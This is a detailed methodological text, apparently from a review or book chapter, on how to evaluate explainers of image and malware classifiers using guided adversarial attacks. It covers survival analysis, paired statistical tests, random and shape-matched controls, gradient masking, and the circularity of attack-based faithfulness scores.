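Moon and colleagues compare attacks only on the images where NES, the weakest attack in their comparison, also succeeded. The averages then cover the same inputs, but this discards the inputs on which only the stronger attack succeeded. If B's four successes were the inputs that A flipped in 10, 10, 20 and 20 steps, the two explainers would tie at an average of 15 steps.

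Statisticians call an observation such as "no flip within 100 steps" censored. The experimenter knows only that the attack needs more than 100 steps. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and survival analysis provides the standard methods for handling it. If $T$ is the number of steps to success, the survival function $S(t)$ is the share of attacks that have not succeeded after $t$ steps, and $1 - S(t)$ is the success curve in the table above.

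One reason to count each failure as 100 steps is that the average then equals the area under the survival curve up to 100 steps, known as the restricted mean. But this mean depends on the budget. If the budget were 1,000 steps and the same attacks still failed, the averages would be 228 for A and 606 for B. The median over all ten inputs depends less on the budget. It is 40 steps for A and more than 100 for B, since fewer than half of B's attacks succeeded.

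If every failed attack used the full budget, the curve is easy to draw from the raw counts. If some stopped early, perhaps because a machine crashed after 30 steps, the Kaplan–Meier estimator can still use them. It estimates the chance of success at each step from the attacks still running. The estimate is valid only if those attacks stopped for reasons unrelated to how hard the input was to flip.

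Researchers have begun to use survival analysis to study attacks on models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to language models under adversarial attack, including accelerated failure time models of the form

$$\log T = \theta^\top Z + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $Z$ holds the characteristics of each case and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If $Z$ recorded which explainer guided the attack, a coefficient of 0.69 would mean that one explainer needed about twice as many steps as the other. However, the three distributions that the paper lists for $T$ all have survival functions that eventually fall to zero, so they assume that every attack would succeed given enough time. A masked attack with a fixed perturbation budget may have no solution at all for some inputs. Such a model is risky for guided attacks, especially for predictions beyond the step budget.

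The success curve is usually the most informative result to publish, because a single budget can hide how the gap between methods changes. In *Square Attack* (2019), the proposed attack led its rivals on one ImageNet model by more than 10 per cent between 100 and 1,000 queries, but by less at the usual budget of 10,000. The curves of two explainers can even cross, when one finds easy flips quickly but the other eventually finds more, so any single ranking depends on the budget.

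### Comparing explainers on the same inputs

Some images are easy to flip whichever segments the attack changes, and others are hard. A comparison of explainers should therefore use the same images for each explainer and pair the results by image. McNemar's test does this for success rates by using only the images where the attack succeeded with one explainer but not the other. If the two explainers were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one.

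In the ten-input example, suppose A flipped every input that B flipped, plus four more. All four unshared successes are A's, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. If B instead flipped both of the inputs on which A failed, A would have six unshared successes and B two, and the probability would be 0.29. The success rates are 80 and 40 per cent in both cases, but with so few inputs, neither case provides convincing evidence of a difference between the methods.

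To compare two explainers on steps to success, the experimenter can count each failed attack as using the full step budget, compute the difference in steps on each input, and run a permutation test. The test randomly swaps the explainers' labels within each input many times and checks how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

The published deepfake results give only totals, so readers can't run a paired test on them. On FS fakes with three segments, SHAP flipped about 20 more images than LIME out of 1,270. If SHAP flipped 20 images that LIME missed and LIME flipped none that SHAP missed, the difference would be highly significant. If SHAP alone flipped 210 and LIME alone flipped 190, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Papers should therefore publish the result for every input, or at least the number of inputs that only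 one explainer in each pair flipped.

The images are not independent either. Tsigos and colleagues took ten frames from each of 127 videos, and attacks on frames of the same face probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the frames were independent, the 95 per cent interval for LIME's 75 per cent success rate would be about ±2.4 points. If all the frames of a video always had the same result, it would be about ±7.5 points. The true uncertainty is somewhere in between. The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between explainers with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling whole videos with replacement and recalculating the difference each time.

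The change in ranking between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP looks less certain than the table suggests. Grad-CAM++ leads by about 40 images with one segment, which could come from as few as four videos. SHAP leads by about 154 images with three segments, which would need at least 16 videos. LIME's lead over SHAP with three segments, at 21 percentage points, is large enough to hold even under the most pessimistic assumption about the frames. Some differences may also be due to chance, because comparing all ten pairs of explainers across twelve combinations of fake type and number of segments makes 120 comparisons. If the explainers were all equally good, about six of these would still be significant at the 5 per cent level.

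*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting success for each example, using whichever attack works best on it. For repeated runs of NES, this means counting an input as flipped if any run succeeds. But this can shrink the differences between explainers. If one explainer's attack succeeds with probability 0.3 per run and another's with probability 0.6, their success rates over five independent runs would be 83 and 99 per cent. The average over single runs shows the difference more clearly, while the best of five better indicates whether a flip is possible. Each explainer should get the same number of runs, whichever measure the experimenter reports.

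A significant difference between two explainers doesn't show that either is better than chance. Neither deepfake evaluation included an attack on randomly chosen segments as a control.

### Which changed features caused the flip

A success rate also doesn't show which of the changed features mattered. An attack might change ten features when only two were needed, and the other eight might have made the prediction harder to flip. Amich and Eshete argue that an overall evasion rate can therefore give a false sense of an attack's effectiveness. For each successful attack, they apply an explainer to the altered input to estimate which way each changed feature pushes the prediction.

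For a changed input $x'$, let $P$ be the number of changed features. For any class $y$, let $\mathrm{pos}(y)$ be the number of these that push towards $y$ according to the explainer, and $\mathrm{neg}(y)$ the number that push away from it. With two classes, such as malware and benign, their two measures for a single input are in effect

$$\mathrm{PSPP} = \frac{\mathrm{neg}(y_{\text{true}})}{P}, \qquad \mathrm{PSPE} = \frac{\mathrm{pos}(y_{\text{true}})}{P}$$

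Per-sample perturbation precision (PSPP) is the share of changes that helped the attack, and per-sample perturbation error (PSPE) is the share that worked against it. With more than two classes, PSPP is the average of two shares. The first is the share of changes that push away from the true class, and the second is the share that push towards a wrong class, averaged over the wrong classes. Features with a weight of zero count towards neither measure.

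Suppose an attack adds ten API calls to a malware sample and the detector now classifies it as benign. According to LIME, four of the added calls push the prediction towards "benign", five push it towards "malware" and one has no effect. PSPP is then 0.4 and PSPE is 0.5. The attack succeeded even though more of the added calls pushed the prediction towards "malware" than towards "benign".

Amich and Eshete summarise a whole test set with two further measures. The high-correlation rate (HCR) is the share of inputs that evade the model and have a PSPP above 0.5. The average perturbation error (APE) is the mean PSPE. They tested eight models: five on a dataset of program behaviour called CuckooTrace, two on a malware dataset called EMBER, and one on MNIST digits. They used LIME for the malware and SHAP for the digits. On average, HCR was 55 per cent and APE was 36 per cent, but the models varied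 widely. APE was below 8 per cent for both EMBER models and 61 per cent for a random forest on CuckooTrace, although the attack had cut the random forest's accuracy from 96 to 18.61 per cent.

The denominator of HCR is unclear. The formula counts only inputs that evaded the model and divides by all attacked inputs, so HCR can't exceed the share that evaded. Yet one EMBER model had an HCR of 95.03 per cent and an accuracy of 56.06 per cent after the attack. If both figures describe the same inputs, at most 44 per cent of them evaded the model. Amich and Eshete probably divided by the successful attacks only, which doesn't match their formula.

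They then used the explanations to guide the attack. They first explained the original prediction, then changed only features that pushed towards the true class. Accuracy after the attack fell by a further 13.4 points on average, and reached zero for four of the five CuckooTrace models. HCR rose from an average of 55 to about 81 per cent, and APE fell from 36 to 16 per cent. The lower accuracy is good evidence that the explanations carried useful information about the models, because accuracy is measured without an explainer. The improvements in HCR and APE are weaker evidence, because the same explainers chose the features and judged the changes.

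For the random forest, guided attacks succeeded on every input, yet according to LIME's explanations, 51 per cent of the changes worked against the attack. Either most of the changes did work against it, or LIME explains this model poorly. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME's linear approximation may be inaccurate for complex models such as random forests. They also found that the attack failed on some inputs with a high PSPP. Their measures are therefore better suited to diagnosing an attack, when there is independent reason to trust the explainer, than to grading explainers.

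An experimenter can also find out which changes mattered without an explainer. Starting from a successful attack, the experimenter undoes one change at a time, queries the model, and restores the change only if the correct label returns. This continues until no remaining change can be undone without losing the flip. In the malware example, this might leave two of the ten added API calls. If some changes are interchangeable, the order of undoing can affect which ones remain, so it is sensible to try several orders. Comparing the remaining features with the explainer's ranking then shows whether its top choices caused the flip or the attack succeeded through lower-ranked features.

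## Controls that a comparison needs

A guided attack may succeed because the explanation is right, but also because the model is fragile, the attack is strong or the marked region has a shape that suits the attack. Controls show how much each factor contributes to the success rate.

### Random and bottom-ranked features

A random control shows how often the attack succeeds without any help from an explanation. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, tested an attack that changes only the values that Integrated Gradients ranks highest. It chooses the changes with BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They then repeated the attack on randomly chosen values and on the values at the bottom of the ranking. They call these values pixels, but each is a single colour channel of a pixel, so 1,000 of them make up 0.51 per cent of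 a 256 by 256 colour image. With cross-entropy loss, the success rates on an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-34, were:

| Values changed | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked | Top minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.46% | 9.09% | 5.40% | 15.4 points |
| 400 | 89.31% | 63.81% | 39.37% | 25.5 points |
| 1,000 | 97.60% | 94.70% | 69.12% | 2.9 points |

A success rate of 97.60 per cent does not strongly support Integrated Gradients, because random values did nearly as well. Comparing the top of the ranking only with the bottom would also have misled readers. With 1,000 values, the top beat the bottom by 28.5 percentage points, but 25.6 of those points came from the bottom doing worse than random.

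The bottom-ranked control is still worth adding, because it shows whether the low end of the ranking is informative. If attacks on the bottom-ranked features succeed as often as attacks on random ones, the explainer has not identified features that matter less than average. Results can also depend on which end of the ranking is tested. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that most deletion tests rank explainers inconsistently depending on whether they remove the most or the least relevant features first.

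An attack may not be able to change bottom-ranked features as much as top-ranked ones. When Zhang and colleagues used FGSM on 40 values, it changed nearly all of them when they were top-ranked, but only 32.8 on average when they were bottom-ranked. One possible reason is that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black values a score of zero, and an attack can't make them any darker. The experimenter should therefore report how many features actually changed. Ranking by absolute score also helps, because it keeps the bottom ranks from filling up with features that count against the prediction.

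The random control has its own sampling error. For 1,000 values, the published rates fit totals of 626 images for the top-ranked attack and 661 for the random one, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have used different images for each. If the samples were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 2.9-point gap runs from about 0.8 to 5.0 points. Using the same images for both attacks would usually narrow the interval. Averaging results over several random masks per image also helps, but counting an image as flipped if any one mask works would inflate the control's success rate.

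### Choosing budgets at which explainers can differ

At 1,000 values, the random control succeeded on 94.70 per cent of images, so no explainer could beat it by more than 5.3 points. Integrated Gradients beat it by 2.9 points, cutting the number of failures by more than half. The small gap is therefore partly a ceiling effect and doesn't prove that the ranking was nearly useless. The opposite problem occurs at 40 values, where most attacks fail whichever features they change.

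*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a masked attack did that with every explainer, its success rate could not distinguish between them, and the experimenter would have to reduce the budget or compare the smallest successful changes instead.

A sensible way to choose the budget is to run the random control on a separate pilot set and look for budgets at which it succeeds on roughly 20 to 80 per cent of images. In the table above, only the budget of 400 values meets this condition, so the experimenter might add budgets of 150 and 250. The explainers' results should not influence this choice, because someone who tries many budgets and reports the one with the widest gap between explainers will exaggerate the difference, and can easily end up favouring their own method.

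The size of the change to each feature matters, as well as the number of features changed. *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (2020) describes an earlier attack, LaVAN, whose noise covers 2 per cent of the pixels and none of the main object. An attack like this can add misleading evidence to a background that had little to do with the original prediction. If the explanation is meant to show what the model relied on in the original image, it is safer to keep each change small and vary the number of features changed.

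As with step budgets, a whole curve is better than one point because the gap between explainers can change with the budget. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, scores attacks over a range of perturbation budgets for a similar reason. The experimenter still has to decide which part of the curve counts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Over the whole curve, Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across the model's layers. Both had an area of 0.336. Over the first 30 per cent of the curve, Gradient Attention Rollout led 0.110 to 0.117 (lower is better), although the confidence intervals overlapped.

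### When a test cannot recognise a random map

The random control can also reveal a problem with the test. If real attribution maps score no better than random ones, the explainers may all be poor, or the test may be unable to distinguish good maps from random ones.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf used random maps to compare four ways of altering an image. The three common ways are deleting the top-ranked pixels, blurring them, and replacing them with the average colour. They altered between 10 and 50 per cent of each image and recorded how often the label changed. They tested seven explainers on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG and an AlexNet that classifies cats and dogs) and five explainers on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

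The fourth method, their proposed remedy, replaces the top-ranked pixels with something realistic:

1. It finds the class that the model considers second most likely for the image.
2. It averages the explanation over patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removes the top-ranked patches.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fills the gaps, with the name of the second class as its prompt.
4. The test counts a success only if the model now predicts that class.
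5. It weights each success by comparing explanations for the second class before and after the repainting. The weight is the share of the new top pixels that are in the repainted area or were already top pixels for that class.

The fourth step excludes label changes unrelated to the picture. With the usual replacements, the new label was sometimes "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

To measure how well each test separated real maps from random ones, Cohen and colleagues scaled its scores from 0 to 1 and calculated the distance between the real explainers' average and the random map's score. Higher values mean better separation:

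| Way of altering the image | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting (their method) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On ViT-B/16, deletion scored 0.19, replacement with the average colour scored 0.54, and inpainting scored 0.57. A test that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

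These distances are less conclusive than they seem. The scaling can exaggerate tiny differences between explainers, and the formula ignores direction, so a test that scored every real map below the random one could still get a high value. Cohen and colleagues also ran a user study with 22 participants and 656 responses, in which people strongly preferred the maps that scored better under inpainting. This preference is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

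Inpainting works only for classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which left 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. It may also favour compact maps, because the generator has difficulty repainting isolated pixels and can more easily draw a new object in a large connected area. The three common tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, while inpainting ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad above it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels produce unnatural images when a test deletes or blurs them, but the generator's difficulty with isolated pixels may also contribute to the difference.

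Poolpol and colleagues found a similar problem with their MRI classifier. When they painted patches black, the two best explainers scored 0.346 and 0.347, barely better than the random ranking's 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the transformer's attention computation, both explainers scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. The maps and the model were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from how the patches were removed. A guided attack should pass the same check before anyone uses it to rank explainers.

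### Equal area and equal shape

Giving every explainer a mask of equal size is harder when an explainer sets the size itself. *Extremal Contours* (2025), which draws a compact outline around the important region, also has a version that aims for a fixed area. If the sizes can't be fixed, the random control should match them image by image, because matching only the average would give some images a much larger mask than the explanation did. The unit used to measure size also matters, because a mask of 1,000 colour values can touch anywhere from 334 to 1,000 pixels.

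Masks of equal area may still differ in shape. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or arranged in a row, column, diagonal or square patch. They attacked four models that match images with captions and two ordinary classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images for each model. An evolutionary search chose the pixels' positions and colours, with up to 30,000 queries per image.

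The best arrangement of altered pixels depended on the model. On ALIGN, which processes images with a convolutional network, altering a patch of 16 pixels succeeded in 99 per cent of untargeted attacks. On CLIP, which uses a vision transformer, targeted attacks with 16 pixels succeeded 68 per cent of the time when the pixels were scattered and 50 per cent when they formed a patch. Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels disturb more of the patches into which a transformer divides the image, whereas a small square can fill the window of a convolutional filter.

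The experiments also included a random version of each shape. On ALIGN, random patches of 16 pixels reached a success rate of 85 per cent in untargeted attacks. This control had an advantage, since the attack could try 30,000 random patches and needed only one to work. Even so, an explainer that marks compact patches could look impressive on such a model if it were compared only with scattered random pixels.

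Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took successful single-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 images and applied the same change to a different pixel. On a ResNet, the attack still worked 31.3 per cent of the time on an adjacent pixel but only 3.1 per cent of the time on a random one. On an older network, LeNet, the figures were 33.1 and 4.9 per cent. A connected region may therefore give the attacker many pixels with similar effects, while scattered pixels cover more parts of the image. For this reason, random pixels can be a surprisingly strong control.

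*Patch-Fool* (2022) separates the effect of spread from that of area by changing 250 pixels in total and distributing them over different numbers of patches. To compare explainers, the experimenter can move each mask to a random place in the image without changing its shape. If the mask works no better in its original position, the explanation's success may be due to the mask's shape. A mask that the same explainer produced for another image is a stricter control, because it also keeps the explainer's usual bias toward certain positions.

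Two recent papers support controls of this kind, although neither uses them for attacks. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) measures how much of an explanation falls inside an expert's outline of the heart chamber. Because the model's architecture gives attribution maps some structure, the paper estimates chance with random maps processed in the same way as the real ones. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that an explanation should beat the best trivial control, which may be a simple guess about position.

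For photographs, the obvious guess is a square in the centre. In the earlier c-Eval example, LIME barely beat a central square. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, includes both a centre map and a random map. An edge map, like the one in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, is another useful control.

### Attack strength and misleading gradients

A weak attack can make a good explanation look bad. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FGSM succeeded on 58.95 per cent of images using the 1,000 top-ranked values, while the BFGS attack succeeded on 69.12 per cent using the bottom-ranked ones. The loss function can also matter more than the ranking. The BFGS attack succeeded on 83.87 per cent of images using the top-ranked values and a loss based on the gap between raw class scores, but on 94.70 per cent using random values and cross-entropy loss.

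A comparison needs to use the same attack, loss function and code for every explainer, because different implementations of the same attack can give different results. *AttackBench* tested 102 attacks and found such inconsistencies, along with five programming errors.

It is better to reduce the budget of a strong attack than to switch to a weaker one, even though weaker attacks may appear to distinguish explanations better. With 1,000 values, the gap between top-ranked and random was 19.6 points for FGSM but only 2.9 for BFGS, because FGSM was further from the ceiling. With 400 values, the gap for BFGS was 25.5 points, and fewer of its failures were likely due to a poor search.

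Even the same attack can treat explainers unequally if the model has misleading gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. The gradient may be close to zero or point in an unhelpful direction although an adversarial example exists nearby. If this affects some parts of the image more than others, an explainer that marks those parts will get a low success rate for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness. There are several ways to check for this:

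- **Remove the limit on the change.** With no mask and a budget of 255/255, an attack could turn the image into any other image, so residual accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a case where a model kept 16 per cent accuracy under such an attack and attributes this to gradient masking. The check doesn't work with a mask, because an attack on a few pixels may have no solution even if they can take any value.
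- **Try an attack that doesn't need gradients.** Such an attack is normally weaker than PGD, so it is a warning sign if it does better. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this check with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and found masking in one of the types of model it tested.
- **Add steps and restarts.** In *MemLoss* (2025), more of either reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged. But convergence alone doesn't rule out masking. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one model survived 400 steps of PGD with a high budget, and the paper attributes this to misleading gradients.

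No single attack is best on every model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that change a limited number of pixels. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient, while Sparse-RS tries random changes and keeps those that improve the attack. On models trained to resist Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS changed many more predictions. But it did worse than Sparse-PGD on three of five ImageNet models, by 9.8 points on one of them.

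The experimenter can run both kinds of attack and use the better result for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this for whole-model robustness. It takes the smallest successful change that any attack in a pool finds, and the whole pool shares one query budget. Each explainer should get the same total budget, and that budget should count gradient computations as well as model outputs, as in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

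### Restarts and other extra chances

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues describe an extreme case of unequal restarts in research on language models. In a published comparison, one attack had 392 tries at each task and the other had only one. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. A success rate over one try and a success rate over 392 tries do not estimate comparable quantities.

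In a comparison of explainers, it may be hard to notice that one has been given extra chances to succeed. A researcher might try three mask sizes for a new explainer, count an image as flipped if any of them works, and use only one size for the older methods. Or the researcher might tune the attack's step size with the new explainer's masks and then use the same step size for the others. It is fairer to tune the attack on random masks and try the same mask sizes for every explainer.

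### Models with different robustness

The success rate depends on how easily the model's answer changes, as well as on the explanation. In the earlier linear example, the model's score was 0.4, and changing feature 1 by 0.15 flipped the answer. If we raise the constant $b$ from −2.9 to −2.5, the score becomes 0.8 and the same attack fails. The weights and contributions haven't changed, so the gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same explanations, which are just as accurate as before. But their success rate on this input has fallen from 100 per cent to zero.

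Real models differ just as widely in how easily they can be attacked. In the targeted attacks by Botocan and colleagues, the best success rate was 74 per cent on ALIGN, under 45 per cent on ResNet-50 and about 25 per cent on VAN, a convolutional classifier. Models also differ in the size of the images they take. When Integrated Gradients chose 100 values to change, the BFGS attack succeeded on 96.72 per cent of images on a CIFAR-10 model and 52.23 per cent on ResNet-34, which was tested on ImageNet. A hundred values are 3.3 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.05 per cent of an ImageNet image. Neither result shows that an explainer works better on one model than on another.

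Adjusting the attack budget for each model until its random control succeeds about half the time makes the gap between the explainer and the control more comparable across models, but not entirely. A good ranking can beat random selection by a wide margin if the model is highly sensitive to a few pixels, while even a perfect ranking will gain little if sensitivity is spread evenly over the image. The safest approach is to compare explainers within each model and report whether their order is the same across models.

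### A protocol

The first seven steps should be complete, and written down with a date, before anyone sees how the explainers perform on the test images.

1. State whether the explanations claim to show sensitivity, contribution or a sufficient set, and which attack result would count in their favour.
2. Fix each explainer's settings and the rule for turning its scores into a mask. The rule should cover signed or absolute scores, whole pixels or colour values, and any averaging over segments.
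3. Choose test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and use the same ones for every explainer. Set aside a separate pilot set. A success rate of 50 per cent on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the general warning that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable.
4. Check the attack on the pilot set without a mask. Remove the limit on the change, double the number of steps and try a gradient-free attack. Replace or combine attacks if any of these checks points to gradient masking.
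5. Run the attack with random masks on the pilot set. Choose at least three budgets at which it succeeds on about 20 to 80 per cent of inputs, separately for each model.
6. Choose the controls. Always include random features, averaged over several draws. Add bottom-ranked features, the explainer's own masks in random positions and, for photographs, a central square.
7. Decide on one main measure, such as the area under the success curve over the chosen budgets. Also fix the number of restarts, the treatment of failed attacks in step counts, the paired test and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
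8. Run every explainer and control with the same code, loss, step size, step budget and number of restarts. Record the result for each input, including the number of features that actually changed.
9. Take a sample of the failed attacks for each explainer and repeat them with more steps and with a gradient-free attack. If this changes the order of the explainers, report both orders and treat the ranking as unsettled.
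10. Publish the full curves and each explainer's lead over its strongest control, with a confidence interval. Report each model separately, and label any analysis that was not in the original plan.

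## Circular results and unnatural inputs

Even with good controls, the test itself faces two objections. One is that guided attacks are circular, because explanations score well for resembling attacks. The other is that attacked inputs are unlike the data the model was trained on, so its response to them may have little to do with how it made the original prediction.

### Why the closest attack gets the best score

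The circularity is clearest in Robustness-$S_r$, the size of the smallest change within the marked features that flips the prediction (lower is better). *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) works out which explanation gets the best possible value. Suppose that, of all the changes that would flip a prediction, the smallest alters 12 features.

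1. An attack restricted to some of the features can never succeed with a smaller change than this, because an unrestricted attack could have made the same change.
2. An attack that may alter those 12 features can make exactly this change, so marking them gives the lowest possible value.
3. Marking further features as well keeps the value at its minimum, because the same change is still available.
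4. Any ranking with the 12 features at the top, in any order, therefore gets the best possible value for every mask of 12 or more features.

An explanation does best on this score when it lists exactly the features that the closest attack changes, even if the model also used other features to make its prediction.

The proof doesn't cover masks of fewer than 12 features, and this gap can be large. In a linear model, the closest attack in the $L_2$ norm changes every feature with a non-zero weight, so the proof may show only that marking the whole image is optimal. But in that model, ranking the features by how far the attack moves them gives an optimal mask of every size. In the earlier example with weights of 3, 1 and 2 and a lead of 0.4, the closest attack moves the features by 0.086, 0.029 and 0.057, so the ranking is 1, 3, 2. The smallest successful change is 0.133 when changing only the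 top feature, 0.111 with the top two and 0.107 with all three. No other ranking does better at any of these sizes.

Fel and colleagues use the proof to support their own explainer, EVA. It starts from the adversarial overlap, which is the largest lead that any wrong class $c'$ can gain over the predicted class $c$ within a set $B$ of allowed changes:

$$\mathrm{AO}(x, B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c}\big[f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

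EVA scores a group of features by how much the overlap falls when the attack can no longer change that group. When the budget exactly equals the size of the closest attack, and there is only one such attack, freezing a feature lowers the overlap if and only if the attack alters that feature. EVA then ranks every altered feature above all the others.

The published scores don't meet these conditions. Computing the exact overlap is infeasible, so EVA uses an upper bound from verification software. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also use a budget of 0.5 for every image instead of each image's own distance. The scores also depend on how tight the bound is. On MNIST, EVA's Robustness-$S_r$ was 0.077 with the loosest bound and 0.069 with the tightest.

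The best reply to the charge of circularity is that every score has some explanation that maximises it. If an explanation is supposed to show sensitivity, the closest attack is a good explanation and should score highly. Circularity becomes a problem when a researcher treats that score as evidence of faithfulness in general, or when the explainer and the test have the same errors.

### A shared search method and a shared goal

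An explainer and an attack that both rely on gradients can miss the same features. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by $0.4 - 4\max(0, a - 0.05) - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to features A and B, and each may change by up to 0.5. Raising A by just over 0.15 flips the prediction, while B has to rise by more than 0.4. The model is therefore more vulnerable through A, but the gradient for A is zero at the original input, so the gradient explainer ranks B first. PGD also follows the gradient, so it flips the prediction by changing only B, and the explainer's wrong ranking seems correct. An attack that doesn't use gradients would expose the mistake.

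Fel and colleagues blame a shared search method for the high scores of Greedy-AS, the explainer that Hsieh and colleagues built to optimise Robustness-$S_r$. Both Greedy-AS and the test use PGD. But the two also share a goal, the smallest successful change. An ablation in the same paper helps to separate these two advantages, because it includes Greedy-AO, a version that still uses attacks but ranks features by adversarial overlap:

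| Explainer | What it looks for | Uses attacks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | Smallest successful change | Yes | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.612 |
| Greedy-AO | Adversarial overlap | Yes | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.752 |
| EVA with random sampling | Adversarial overlap | No | 0.067 | 0.022 | not reported |
| EVA | Adversarial overlap | No | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.758 |
| Gradient | Sensitivity | No | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.769 |

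Greedy-AO uses the same kind of attack as Greedy-AS, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it scores about the same as EVA. Most of Greedy-AS's advantage on these datasets therefore seems to come from the shared goal. On MNIST, the two explainers that use attacks come first and second, but the gaps are small.

The advantage did not carry over to other tests. On MNIST, Greedy-AS had the worst deletion and insertion scores of the nine explainers that Fel and colleagues compared. This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues, who also used random replacement values but found that it scored best on both. Differences in the models or settings may explain the discrepancy. Fel and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets per round instead of 5,000, and added 10 per cent of the features at a time instead of 5 per cent.

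### Explainers built from attacks

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, turn an attack into an explanation. Their explainer, AXAI, runs PGD on the whole image with an $L_2$ budget and keeps the 15 per cent of pixel values that the attack lowered most and the 15 per cent that it raised most. It then divides the image into segments and marks those where these values are densest.

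To check the 15 per cent threshold, Rahnama and Tseng ran PGD again on parts of each image. When PGD could change only the 30 per cent of values that AXAI keeps, accuracy fell to 16 per cent for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Accuracy was 78 and 88 per cent respectively when PGD could change only the other 70 per cent. They conclude that the selected values have the largest effect on the predictions.

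This is close to running the same experiment twice. The first attack changed these values most because their gradients were large, so a second run of the same attack was likely to succeed by changing them. The result shows that PGD can do most of its damage through less than a third of the image, but it isn't independent evidence that the original prediction depended on that third. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a random 30 per cent of values. One figure for AlexNet looks like a misprint. Accuracy is 26 per cent when the attack may change the middle 80 per cent of values and 50 per cent when it may change the middle 90 per cent, although the larger set contains the smaller one.

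Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, also build an explainer from attacks, but they grade it without one. Where Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line, their explainer, AttEXplore++, follows the path of an attack:

$$A_i = \sum_t \Delta x_i^{t}\, g_i(x^{t})$$

At each step $t$, the method multiplies the change in feature $i$ by that feature's gradient information $g_i$ and adds up the products. The gradient information comes from attacks designed to fool other models as well as the one under attack.

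On 1,000 ImageNet images, AttEXplore++ had the highest insertion score on four of five models. On Inception-v3 it scored 0.534, compared with 0.227 for Integrated Gradients. But on deletion, where lower is better, it did worse than Integrated Gradients on all five models (0.050 against 0.027 on Inception-v3). Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main measure because a network's weakness to adversarial changes can make deletion scores misleading. That may be true, but insertion is also the test on which their explainer does better. These results suggest that an explainer built from attacks can do well on a test that doesn't involve attacks, though not on every such test.

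### Adversarial samples inside LIME

In their 2025 follow-up, Tsigos and colleagues added an adversarial attack to four existing explainers of deepfake detectors. LIME, for example, normally replaces some segments of a face with the image's average colour. In the new version, an NES attack first changes the whole fake image until the detector classifies it as real or 80 iterations have passed. LIME then replaces segments of the fake with the matching segments of the attacked image. The main reason for the change is that these segments differ so little from the originals that the result still looks like a face.

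They graded the explainers with the NES attack from their 2024 evaluation. With the new version of LIME, the detector's accuracy fell further in all 12 combinations of fake type and number of segments, by an extra 10.5 percentage points on average and up to 18.5. With SHAP, the extra drop averaged about 14 points. The results for the other two explainers were mixed. SOBOL did worse than before on Face2Face fakes, and RISE did worse on both Face2Face and FaceSwap fakes, by as much as 16 points.

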